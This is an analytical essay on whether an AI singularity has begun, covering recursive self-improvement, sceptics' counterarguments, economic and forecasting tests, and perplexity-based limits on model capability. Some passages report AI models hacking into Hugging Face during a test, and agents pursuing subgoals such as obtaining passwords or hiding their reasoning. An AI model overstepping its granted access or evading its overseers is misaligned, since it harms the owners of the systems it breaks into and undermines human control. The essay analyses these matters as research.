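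Scientific agreement can come late. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was something like a consensus. Yet Cotra, who is very worried about AI, has some sympathy for people who object to basing policy on estimates like Irving's. Science is slow partly because its rules keep out evidence that only people who are already convinced would accept. If governments dropped those rules for AI, they would have little basis for rejecting the next confident forecast with a different number.

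A more hopeful possibility is that AI improves gradually, so leaders can judge the risk from strong, visibly dangerous systems instead of extrapolating from weak ones. People who dismiss the risk today might then change their minds quickly. This would leave less time than Irving wants, but perhaps enough. Gradual improvement would not help if the change from manageable to unmanageable were still sudden, or if the systems hid it.

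### Knowing when the line has been crossed

Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. People who say it has not arrived should therefore explain what would change their minds. Two possible answers follow from Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument: the start of full recursive self-improvement, and the loss of control.

The first is fairly testable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process where the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Neither a rising share of AI in research nor a better version of one component establishes that this is happening. For the autonomous kind, the paper says people should specify how much human involvement remains and where. One test could be whether a laboratory's AI had produced several models in succession, each better than the last at building the next, with people contributing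 almost nothing. Somebody inside the laboratory could probably answer that, but outsiders would need an auditor, which gives Ó hÉigeartaigh another reason to want one.

People would be unlikely to tell from daily life that the singularity had arrived, and it could happen years before most of them felt any effect. Favaro and Clark point out that even a fully self-improving AI couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows.

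Loss of control matters more on Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition, but it is harder to test for. People learn that they can't stop a system when they try to and fail. Stopping one system proves little about whether they could stop a more capable one later, especially one that can hide its reasoning. Favaro and Clark concede that people may be unable to build tools that show whether alignment is improving or decaying from one generation of models to the next. The Week mentions a more useful sign, which is autonomy growing faster than the controls on it. Because this is a trend, people could in principle measure it while they still had time to act.

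People who think the singularity is close are therefore clearer about self-improvement than about the singularity itself. Without a clear threshold, they could keep saying we are in the "foothills" however far AI advances. Oversight, audits and public debate can start without a threshold, but a conditional slowdown needs one as a trigger. Anthropic acknowledges this and hasn't yet proposed one. Irving avoids the problem by calling for a pause now, but that means asking governments to act before they have the evidence they would normally demand.

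## The case that today's AI is not heading for a singularity

Both "the eve" and "the foothills" imply that today's AI is heading for a singularity. Other critics doubt that. Some think language models are the wrong kind of system to start one. Others accept that the models may keep improving, but expect institutions and markets to limit how fast this changes the world. Most of these critics do not say that superintelligence is impossible.

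### Frozen weights

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, argue that a model with fixed weights can't make itself smarter. They grant that models help improve parts of the systems around them by generating training data, tuning prompts or writing code for the software that runs an agent. But people still start every round of training or engineering.

All of this is accurate, but it doesn't count against an intelligence explosion as Good described it. His ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine and doesn't need to rewrite itself. If each frozen model produces the next, capability can rise with each one even though none of them learns while in use.

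The point that people start every improvement is harder to dismiss, but starting one can take very little work. Altman's "button" is a process that a person starts and may never touch again. The important measure is the share of the work that people do after that, which has been falling. Anthropic reports that its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write and edit entire files. In July, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol leaves this out.

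Stronger evidence came in November from METR, which evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives reasons for caution: Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, two weeks before its shares were due to start trading, and METR itself attached "substantial uncertainty" to the 80 per cent. Even if the true figure is half that, frozen weights are not stopping AI from speeding up the work on its successors. The autumn weakened this argument more than any of the sceptics' others.

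A better version of the argument is about learning on the job. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, observes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, so they can sleep on it and come back better equipped. Today's systems can't do this. An agent can keep notes, but the model that reads them is no better at the problem than it was the day before. This limit would make each model a worse researcher than its test scores suggest, which would slow self-improvement without ruling it out. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related argument that friction will keep the gains from compounding, even though coding assistants are setting up a year or more of rapid progress.

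The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody knows how to build something smarter than people, so nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build it, and the claim that this is likely by 2030 is baseless. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that by the same reasoning, no one could ever forecast a technology that didn't exist yet. He seems to be right, and language models are further evidence against her argument. No engineer could write down the operations by which a language model parses a sentence, but engineers built language models by setting up a training process that found those operations. Hattiangadi's argument is stronger against people who confidently predict a date.

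### Goals that people supply

Riemer and Peter also stress that a model has no goals of its own. Without the prompt and the software that keeps supplying the goal, they write, "nothing happens inside of it". Human goals, by contrast, come from having to eat, sleep and belong.

This is a strong objection to the idea that machines are becoming conscious and starting to want things, but Good's argument doesn't depend on that idea. A machine takes the step his argument requires when it designs a better machine, even if engineers asked it to.

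A system can also escape people's control while pursuing a goal they gave it. A private detective who burgles an office is pursuing his client's goal, but the client may never have asked for a burglary. Riemer and Peter themselves think the models that broke into Hugging Face were simply trying to solve the test OpenAI had set them. An agent on a long task also has to choose intermediate goals, such as getting a password or more computing time, and it writes these into its record. The software then feeds them back to the model just as it does the original instruction, though the person who wrote the prompt may never see them.

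The argument does show that if an agent depends on ordinary software to keep going, whoever runs that software can stop it, as OpenAI did. That protects people as long as they notice a problem in time and want to stop the agent. The autumn's results don't bear on this, because a mathematician who gives a model an open problem also gives it a goal, and the model can solve the problem without wanting anything.

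### No single scale

Riemer and Peter argue that the claim that machines will "surpass" people wrongly assumes that both kinds of intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". Human intelligence belongs to a living body that learns continuously by acting in the world. A model has no body and no needs, but it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It will beat nearly everybody at drafting a contract and then fail at something any child can do. They think people overlook these differences because the systems talk as we do, an illusion they call "anthropomorphic seduction".

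Riemer and Peter are right that no single number captures intelligence, but you can compare a machine with people without one. If a machine were at least as good as the best person at every intellectual task, and better at some, it would surpass people however you weighted the tasks. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in roughly this way, as one that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities. Today's AI doesn't meet that standard, because of the failures that Riemer and Peter mention. So their argument is good evidence that AI has not surpassed people in every intellectual activity, but not that it never could.

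In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything humans can. He suggests getting there by paying people to be recorded doing whatever AI can't yet do, then adding the recordings to the next training run.

The consequences may not depend on AI having the full range of abilities, though. An AI that was very bad at packing a suitcase could still be better than anyone at AI research, and Chalmers's argument requires only one self-amplifying ability. Serious harm might not require an intelligence explosion either. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about such an explosion, and he increasingly doubts that it's the right discussion to have.

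The mathematical results of 2026 are what you would expect if intelligence is not a single scale, but that is little comfort. AI changed a whole field within months even though it remained poor at many ordinary things.

### Undefined claims and an economy that looks the same

Since the people announcing a singularity never define it, Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, tries out other people's definitions, and finds that the claim fails on each:

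- **Technology growing beyond human control.** People can still shut the systems off, and he thinks it is mainly greed that stops them.
- **People merging with AI through brain interfaces**, which is one of Kurzweil's versions. This clearly hasn't happened.
- **A future that nobody can see into.** Marcus doesn't think we have reached that point.
- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** Marcus finds this claim laughable. In a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, he had listed ten things that AI as good as the best people ought to be able to do. By his count, current AI could do no more than two.

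This is a sensible way to treat a claim that its makers have left vague, because it works whichever of these definitions Altman had in mind. But Marcus was writing soon after the July podcast, and his answers on foresight and on Good's machine have held up worst since then. If experts in January could not foresee what AI would do in mathematics by December, foresight has failed in at least one field. His count of two also describes AI as it was last summer. His first two answers don't depend on what AI can prove, so the events of the autumn don't weaken them.

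Marcus also argues that the economy doesn't look as it would if a singularity were under way. He describes a "Klarna Effect", named after a payments company, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now say they need to add workers because of AI's costs and limitations. There is also no sign of the "age of abundance" that Musk has promised.

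That is fair evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a system might prove theorems and still be too unreliable or expensive to handle customer complaints, and because hiring responds slowly to new technology. No mathematical result could refute Marcus on this point, but rehiring can't show that progress in the laboratory has stalled.

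He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it most likely won't come this decade. He warns that it could be out of our control if people don't take safety far more seriously. He calls Hassabis's "foothills" a safer claim, which puts his position closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's than his tone suggests.

In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called fears of mass unemployment and human extinction absurd, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026). By September he was saying that AGI had arrived, without defining it. The Next Web (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

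### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed alternative to the singularity view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

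Their reason is that the word "intelligence" combines two different things. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they separate it into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Kapoor said in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they have any power in the real world. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from having the most effective brain on Earth.

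The distinction is sound, but capability can lead to power in at least two ways. People may give a system power because it is convenient, as a firm does when it lets an agent spend its money. A system may also take power, as OpenAI's models did when they were good enough at hacking to get access that nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to give them.

Narayanan addresses the first of these. He says that a future where AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned, and that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. Here he is arguing for what should happen rather than predicting what will. The 2025 essay explicitly presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription, but someone could fully accept the prescription and still expect people not to follow it.

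### Slow adoption

The prediction depends on a chain of stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt them and rearrange their work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they got much out of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those numbers are old now, but they show that many people can use a technology without relying on it much.

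Reliability is one reason for the gap. Suppose an agent scores 70 per cent on a test. It might succeed every time on seven out of ten kinds of task, in which case a company can use it for those seven. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes the two cases. The team found that accuracy had risen sharply across models from roughly the past two years, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

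Another reason is that AI may speed up only a small part of a job. Narayanan and his colleagues divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something you can answer for. They estimate that writing and debugging make up about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, making that third instantaneous would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. Consistent with this, Narayanan reported in a September note on a chart from Anthropic that many companies now have AI write almost all their code but release software only moderately faster, and that it isn't clear users are any better off.

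If METR's estimate is right, though, AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by more than that. If the pace has doubled and 80 per cent of the gain is due to AI, then AI has sped up progress roughly 1.8 times. So either writing code is a larger share of AI research than of ordinary software work, or AI is also making some of the decisions.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on how much thinking anyone does. Clinical trials can need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. theahura's recordings wouldn't help with either. This argument is the most durable part of the case, and the autumn's results don't weaken it, because proving a new theorem doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

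But slow adoption delays benefits much more than it delays harm. A cure has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, whereas a computer attack needs no approval. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that a long causal chain links capability to impact, and that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI. That chain can be very short, though, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

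Bottlenecks can also loosen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people too often identify a bottleneck and treat the discussion as over. They ask, for instance, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. The question is constructive, but removing each bottleneck would also remove a reason to expect change to take decades.

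### Self-improvement without an explosion

In July, Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he takes seriously. He argues that people lump together four separate achievements, none of which implies any of the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He agrees that "AGI is already here" in one sense, since today's models could transform the economy once people have dealt with the obstacles to using them, which he thinks will take a couple of decades.

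Narayanan also thinks the term "self-improvement" covers too many different things. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its own design, and a program automatically keeps the ones that work. Researchers have done this in some form for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects near-term self-improvement mostly to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those gains. He doubts that it will make them more creative, because nobody knows how to test for that.

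Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent got one question, six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half their credit unspent.

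Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, with one task repeated on GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models have since overtaken both. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI-produced research, cautions that such tests used older models than those that produced most of the results it covers. The failures show that an AI can do good engineering without good research judgement, but not how large that gap is as of December.

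Discoveries made in the autumn weakened one of Narayanan's claims. In July he said language models seemed to be nowhere close to the eureka moments of human science, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. Those exceptions no longer look narrow. He could fairly reply that he expected AI to do well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but finding a proof can still take a great deal of creativity.

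By September, Narayanan had stopped relying on such limits, which he said AI might soon overcome. He gave more weight to the older puzzle of why science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down while individual scientists have become more productive. AI might worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He also expects people to keep doing the in-between work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. His position is now harder to refute because it no longer predicts that AI will fail at anything in particular.

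In the same note, he wrote that the human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the process, but he conceded that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) could break that balance. He therefore thinks a closed loop of AI building AI is a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh expect very different futures, but both would start by watching for such a loop.

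### Cheap computing on a knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin approaches the question through prices. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Most of the post is his review of Kurzweil's book, which he first published as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He thinks the review already contained the analysis needed in today's argument about AI and growth.

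Quiggin noticed that his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Transport had barely improved, even though computing had advanced rapidly. One reader objected that the delay was legal rather than technological, since a local publisher or a download could have supplied the book far sooner. That is true, but it supports the sceptics, because the technology existed and institutions still delayed its use.

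His main argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, which is how strongly people's use of computing responds to its price. If the elasticity is *e*, a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by about *e* per cent, and total spending changes in proportion to the price raised to the power 1 − *e*. Suppose the price halves ten times, to about a thousandth of what it was:

| Elasticity | Spending on computing afterwards |
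|---|---|
| 0.5 | About one thirty-second of what it was |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | About 32 times what it was |

If the figure is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above one, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up towards the pace of computing itself. Things continue much as they are only if the figure is very close to one, which is why Quiggin calls it a knife-edge. In 2005 he guessed it was a little above one. He suggested it might stay near one because many problems are like weather forecasting, where each small improvement takes a multiple of the computing power. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth.

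*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), posted on 29 November, applies this to AI. If superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may radically change fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money the big data-centre companies have invested will be lost. Quiggin finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

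However, the elasticity could change. It stayed near one during decades when computers could do only a small part of most people's work. If AI could do much more of that work, people would have many more uses for cheap computing, and the old figure would be a poor guide. The argument is also about computing's share of the economy, and a laboratory could build a dangerous system even if that share stayed small.

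It matters for self-improvement mainly because of funding. Training successor models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which investors are funding in the expectation of revenue that may not come. If the boom in data centres ended, as Quiggin expects in his second scenario, laboratories would have far less computing power to build the next generation. The autumn's breakthroughs are consistent with that scenario, which already allows for the transformation of mathematics. A surge in paid use of AI in fields that have so far changed very little would count against it.

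## What would show that a singularity had arrived

Altman says the singularity has begun and Ó hÉigeartaigh says it has not, but neither has named an observation that would show who is right. Others have proposed tests for parts of the singularity, and these are easiest to group by the five elements that writers have included in their definitions.

Good's definition offers a test for intelligence above the human level. His machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, so a single activity at which people still do better would refute the claim that such a machine exists. Marcus's list of ten tasks is a more practical version of this test.

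In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal for self-improvement, saying it wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later took a more cautious line. They now expect that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the research by then, alongside the company's own researchers. This forecast is much harder to prove wrong than the original goal, because nobody has said what fraction counts as significant.

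To test for acceleration, you need a scale that stays the same from year to year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index of general capability for this. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. That is a real acceleration, but one speed-up only makes the line steeper. In Yudkowsky's arithmetic each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the evidence to look for is a series of speed-ups at shorter and shorter intervals. For the economy as a whole, the fullest set of tests comes from Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

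| Element | Would count for it | Would count against it | Who has proposed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above human level | AI beats the best people at every intellectual task | People still do some intellectual task better | Good; Marcus |
| Self-improvement | Several models in a row build better successors with almost no human work | Progress stalls when researchers step back | Favaro and Clark; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
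| Acceleration | Doubling times keep getting shorter | Growth is steady or slowing | Epoch AI; Nordhaus |
| Unpredictability | Forecasts a year ahead do no better than guessing, in many fields | Good forecasters keep beating chance | Altman, loosely |
| Loss of control | People try to stop or correct AI systems and fail | Shutdowns and corrections keep working as systems get stronger | Szczerba; Jackson |

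### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, uses "singularity" to mean a point after which economic growth rises sharply, as ever faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. One way to measure the size of that change is how long output takes to double, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years at a steady annual growth rate *g*.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years |
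|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 4 per cent | 18 years | 1.5 times as large |
| 20 per cent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times as large |

A child born into an economy growing at 20 per cent a year would turn eighteen in one about 27 times as large.

Cheap computing alone doesn't produce growth like that. Nordhaus (2017), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. Growth did not take off, because the economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus writes that people may love their phones, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". Whether growth takes off depends on how easily information can replace everything else, either in what people buy or in how firms produce it.

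This is because each sector adds to overall growth in proportion to its share of spending. As a rough calculation, suppose productivity rises by 50 per cent a year in information and by 1 per cent everywhere else. If information makes up 5 per cent of spending, the economy grows by about 3.5 per cent. If people respond to falling prices by spending a smaller share on it, say 1 per cent, growth drops to about 1.5 per cent. If its share rises to half, growth exceeds 25 per cent. Quiggin's knife-edge rests on the same reasoning.

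Nordhaus tested the demand side with American data on 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929, comparing the change in each category's price with the change in spending on it. Spending tended to fall where prices fell, so the fast-improving sectors were not taking a growing share of spending. Even if they had been, overall growth could only have approached the growth rate of the information sector. Growth without limit would also require information to replace labour and materials in production.

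He therefore looked for six signs of that in production. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them.

| Measure | What it should do as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speed up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approach 100 per cent | Rising, but about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Fall very fast | Falling slowly, outside computers |
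| Capital relative to output | Rise | Falling slowly |
| Information's share of all capital | Approach 100 per cent | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | Growth slowing |

Wages rise in the last row, though many people expect a singularity to ruin them. In Nordhaus's model, labour's share of output shrinks, but output grows so fast that wages rise anyway. If output per worker rises tenfold while labour's share halves, the average wage is five times what it was.

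There are seven tests, including one of consumer spending. A commenter on the forum post counts five as failed and says the other two point to a singularity more than a hundred years away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

That was a reasonable reading of his data, which predated the present generation of AI. The hundred-year figures deserve less weight, because he got them by extending slow trends in a straight line, and a singularity would break those trends. His tests also concern the use of information in ordinary production, so they could miss AI rapidly improving AI in a laboratory.

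The paper does describe a mechanism closer to Good's. In this model, the number of researchers is constant and the stock of knowledge, *A*, grows each year by an amount proportional to *A* raised to the power β. The growth rate declines if β is below 1 and stays constant if β equals 1. If β is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and when β is 2 it follows the same curve, 1/*x*, that Kurzweil used to explain the word "singularity". Nordhaus says economists have not taken this case seriously because productivity growth has not accelerated and the model leaves out diminishing returns to research. AI that did research would be a reason to reconsider the case, since advances in knowledge would then also increase the number of researchers.

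Recent economic growth looks ordinary. The American economy grew by roughly 2 per cent in 2025, and no large economy has come near 20 per cent in 2026. American output per hour grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the 2010s, which is the direction Nordhaus's productivity test requires. But it grew about as fast during the computer boom around 2000, and no singularity followed. Some of the recent growth also comes from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not they turn out to be very useful.

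The economic tests show that the economy is not in a singularity, but they can't rule out one that has started in a few laboratories and not yet reached the rest of the world.

### Scoring forecasts

People could test for unpredictability by writing down forecasts with dates and probabilities, then scoring them. A standard method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything always scores 0.25.

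To find out whether foresight is shrinking, you would average the scores separately for forecasts made one, two and five years ahead. If forecasters used to beat 0.25 at five years and now manage it only at one, foresight has shrunk. This would let other people check Altman's remark that he cannot say what 2029 will bring. The comparison would mean little unless the questions were about equally hard each year.

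Most of the forecasts people made in 2025 about 2026 can't be scored this way. Altman's forecast of systems that could work out new insights came true, but he gave no probability, and even a very minor insight would have fulfilled it. A reader in 2025 would not have learned from it to expect AI to transform mathematics. By his account, hardly any experts expected that even in January.

Extending the past trend would also have produced a poor forecast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then at a rate of 0.156 a year. A forecast for 2026 based on the earlier rate would have predicted about a seventh of the actual pace.

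These examples suggest that people in 2025 underestimated how quickly the technology would advance. Altman has admitted to the opposite mistake about the economy, where he expected AI to upend the software industry sooner than it did. A consistent error is a weak sign of a singularity, because forecasters can correct for it. Unpredictability in the strong sense would mean that forecasters adjusted for their past mistakes and still did no better than chance.

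The unpredictability would also have to extend well beyond AI research, because surprises in one field can leave other things predictable. A mathematician astonished by the year's theorems, for example, can still predict the university's enrolment quite accurately.

### Autonomy and controls

Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, wants companies to find out how much their AI already does unsupervised, and to know what "evidence would show autonomy increasing faster than their controls". Companies could apply this test without waiting for a disaster.

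Szczerba gives no formula, but one could measure autonomy as the amount of work AI agents do between human decisions, and control as the amount of that work people can check. Suppose a company's reviewers can check everything its agents do at first, but the agents' output doubles every six months while the reviewers' capacity grows by 20 per cent a year. After two years, the agents do 16 times as much work and the reviewers can check 1.44 times as much, which is 9 per cent of the total. The company could see this problem even if no agent had disobeyed anyone.

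A falling percentage doesn't prove that control is being lost. Banks don't have a person check every card payment, but they manage because they can spot and reverse most fraud. So it would be better to also measure how long people take to notice a serious error, whether they can undo it, and how long a shutdown takes. Companies could test this by planting errors, as schools hold fire drills.

Brian Jackson sets conditions that are harder to meet. People must have lost control, and the AI must set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Self-sustenance is probably the easiest to test, by checking whether the system would keep running somewhere else if its owner stopped paying for its computers. It is much harder to establish whether a goal is the system's own, since an agent writes itself new instructions on any long task. An AI could also sustain itself while pursuing a goal that people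 gave it. It would not meet Jackson's conditions, but it would be just as hard to stop. Szczerba's test seems more useful for detecting danger, because it could give a warning while people were still in charge.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed measuring AI's progress against limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out two principles for these limits. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers must show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one.

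OpenAI suggests expressing a limit in terms of perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Before each token (a word or word fragment), the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Testers take the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

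OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. The change looks small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

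In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) still takes the number so seriously because, in his view, the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a great deal of data, and most other methods make use of what that training has produced. To predict the next line of a program well, a model needs some grasp of what the program is for.

He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Yudkowsky makes the same point about the past in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), where he remarks that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So even if the loss is fairly predictable, a developer could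 still be surprised by what the model can do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting, for instance, how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he doesn't think it would work as a limit on its own.

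He mainly objects that loss covers only that first stage, called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a third model, o3, with roughly the same loss and a score of 149. A limit on loss would have treated all three as equally capable.

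Kaplan also worries that such a limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then jump ahead once the limit was raised. Because each company measures loss on its own code, nobody can tell from the published figures who is closer to a limit.

The last problem is probably the easiest to solve. It arises partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a one-in-four chance, its perplexity per token is 4. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a one-in-two chance, the word is just as uncertain, but the perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to the limit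 than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text.

Cheating is more troublesome. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch something this crude, but subtler versions may exist. If a company changes its training for other reasons, it may also be unclear whether that counts as cheating.

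In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much Kaplan's main objection matters. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's capability from its loss and release date. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would work harder on everything the cap left out.

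Larsen and colleagues raise a more serious possibility for anyone hoping to detect a singularity. They think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, AI could start building better AI systems while the loss stayed flat. They still support the proposal as a start that developers could add to.

Perplexity has another weakness for limiting AI relative to people, because there is no useful human score. Language models were better than people at guessing the next token long before anybody thought they were more intelligent. A loss of 0.70 therefore does not directly measure how far a model exceeds a person. Somebody would have to test the model on things people do to find that out.

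Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Kaplan's reply does call for outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the laboratories. A number that outsiders had verified could serve as the trigger that a conditional slowdown needs, but crossing it would not show that a singularity had arrived.

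### Whether it takes all five

If AI passed only some of these tests, whether a singularity had arrived would depend on which ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition requires unpredictability and loss of control, but not self-improvement.

Failed forecasts and a loss of control are not enough by themselves. In early 2020, forecasts failed all over the world and governments could not control a virus, but nobody called that a singularity. The evidence would also have to show that AI was the cause, and you would want the tests of capability and acceleration for that.

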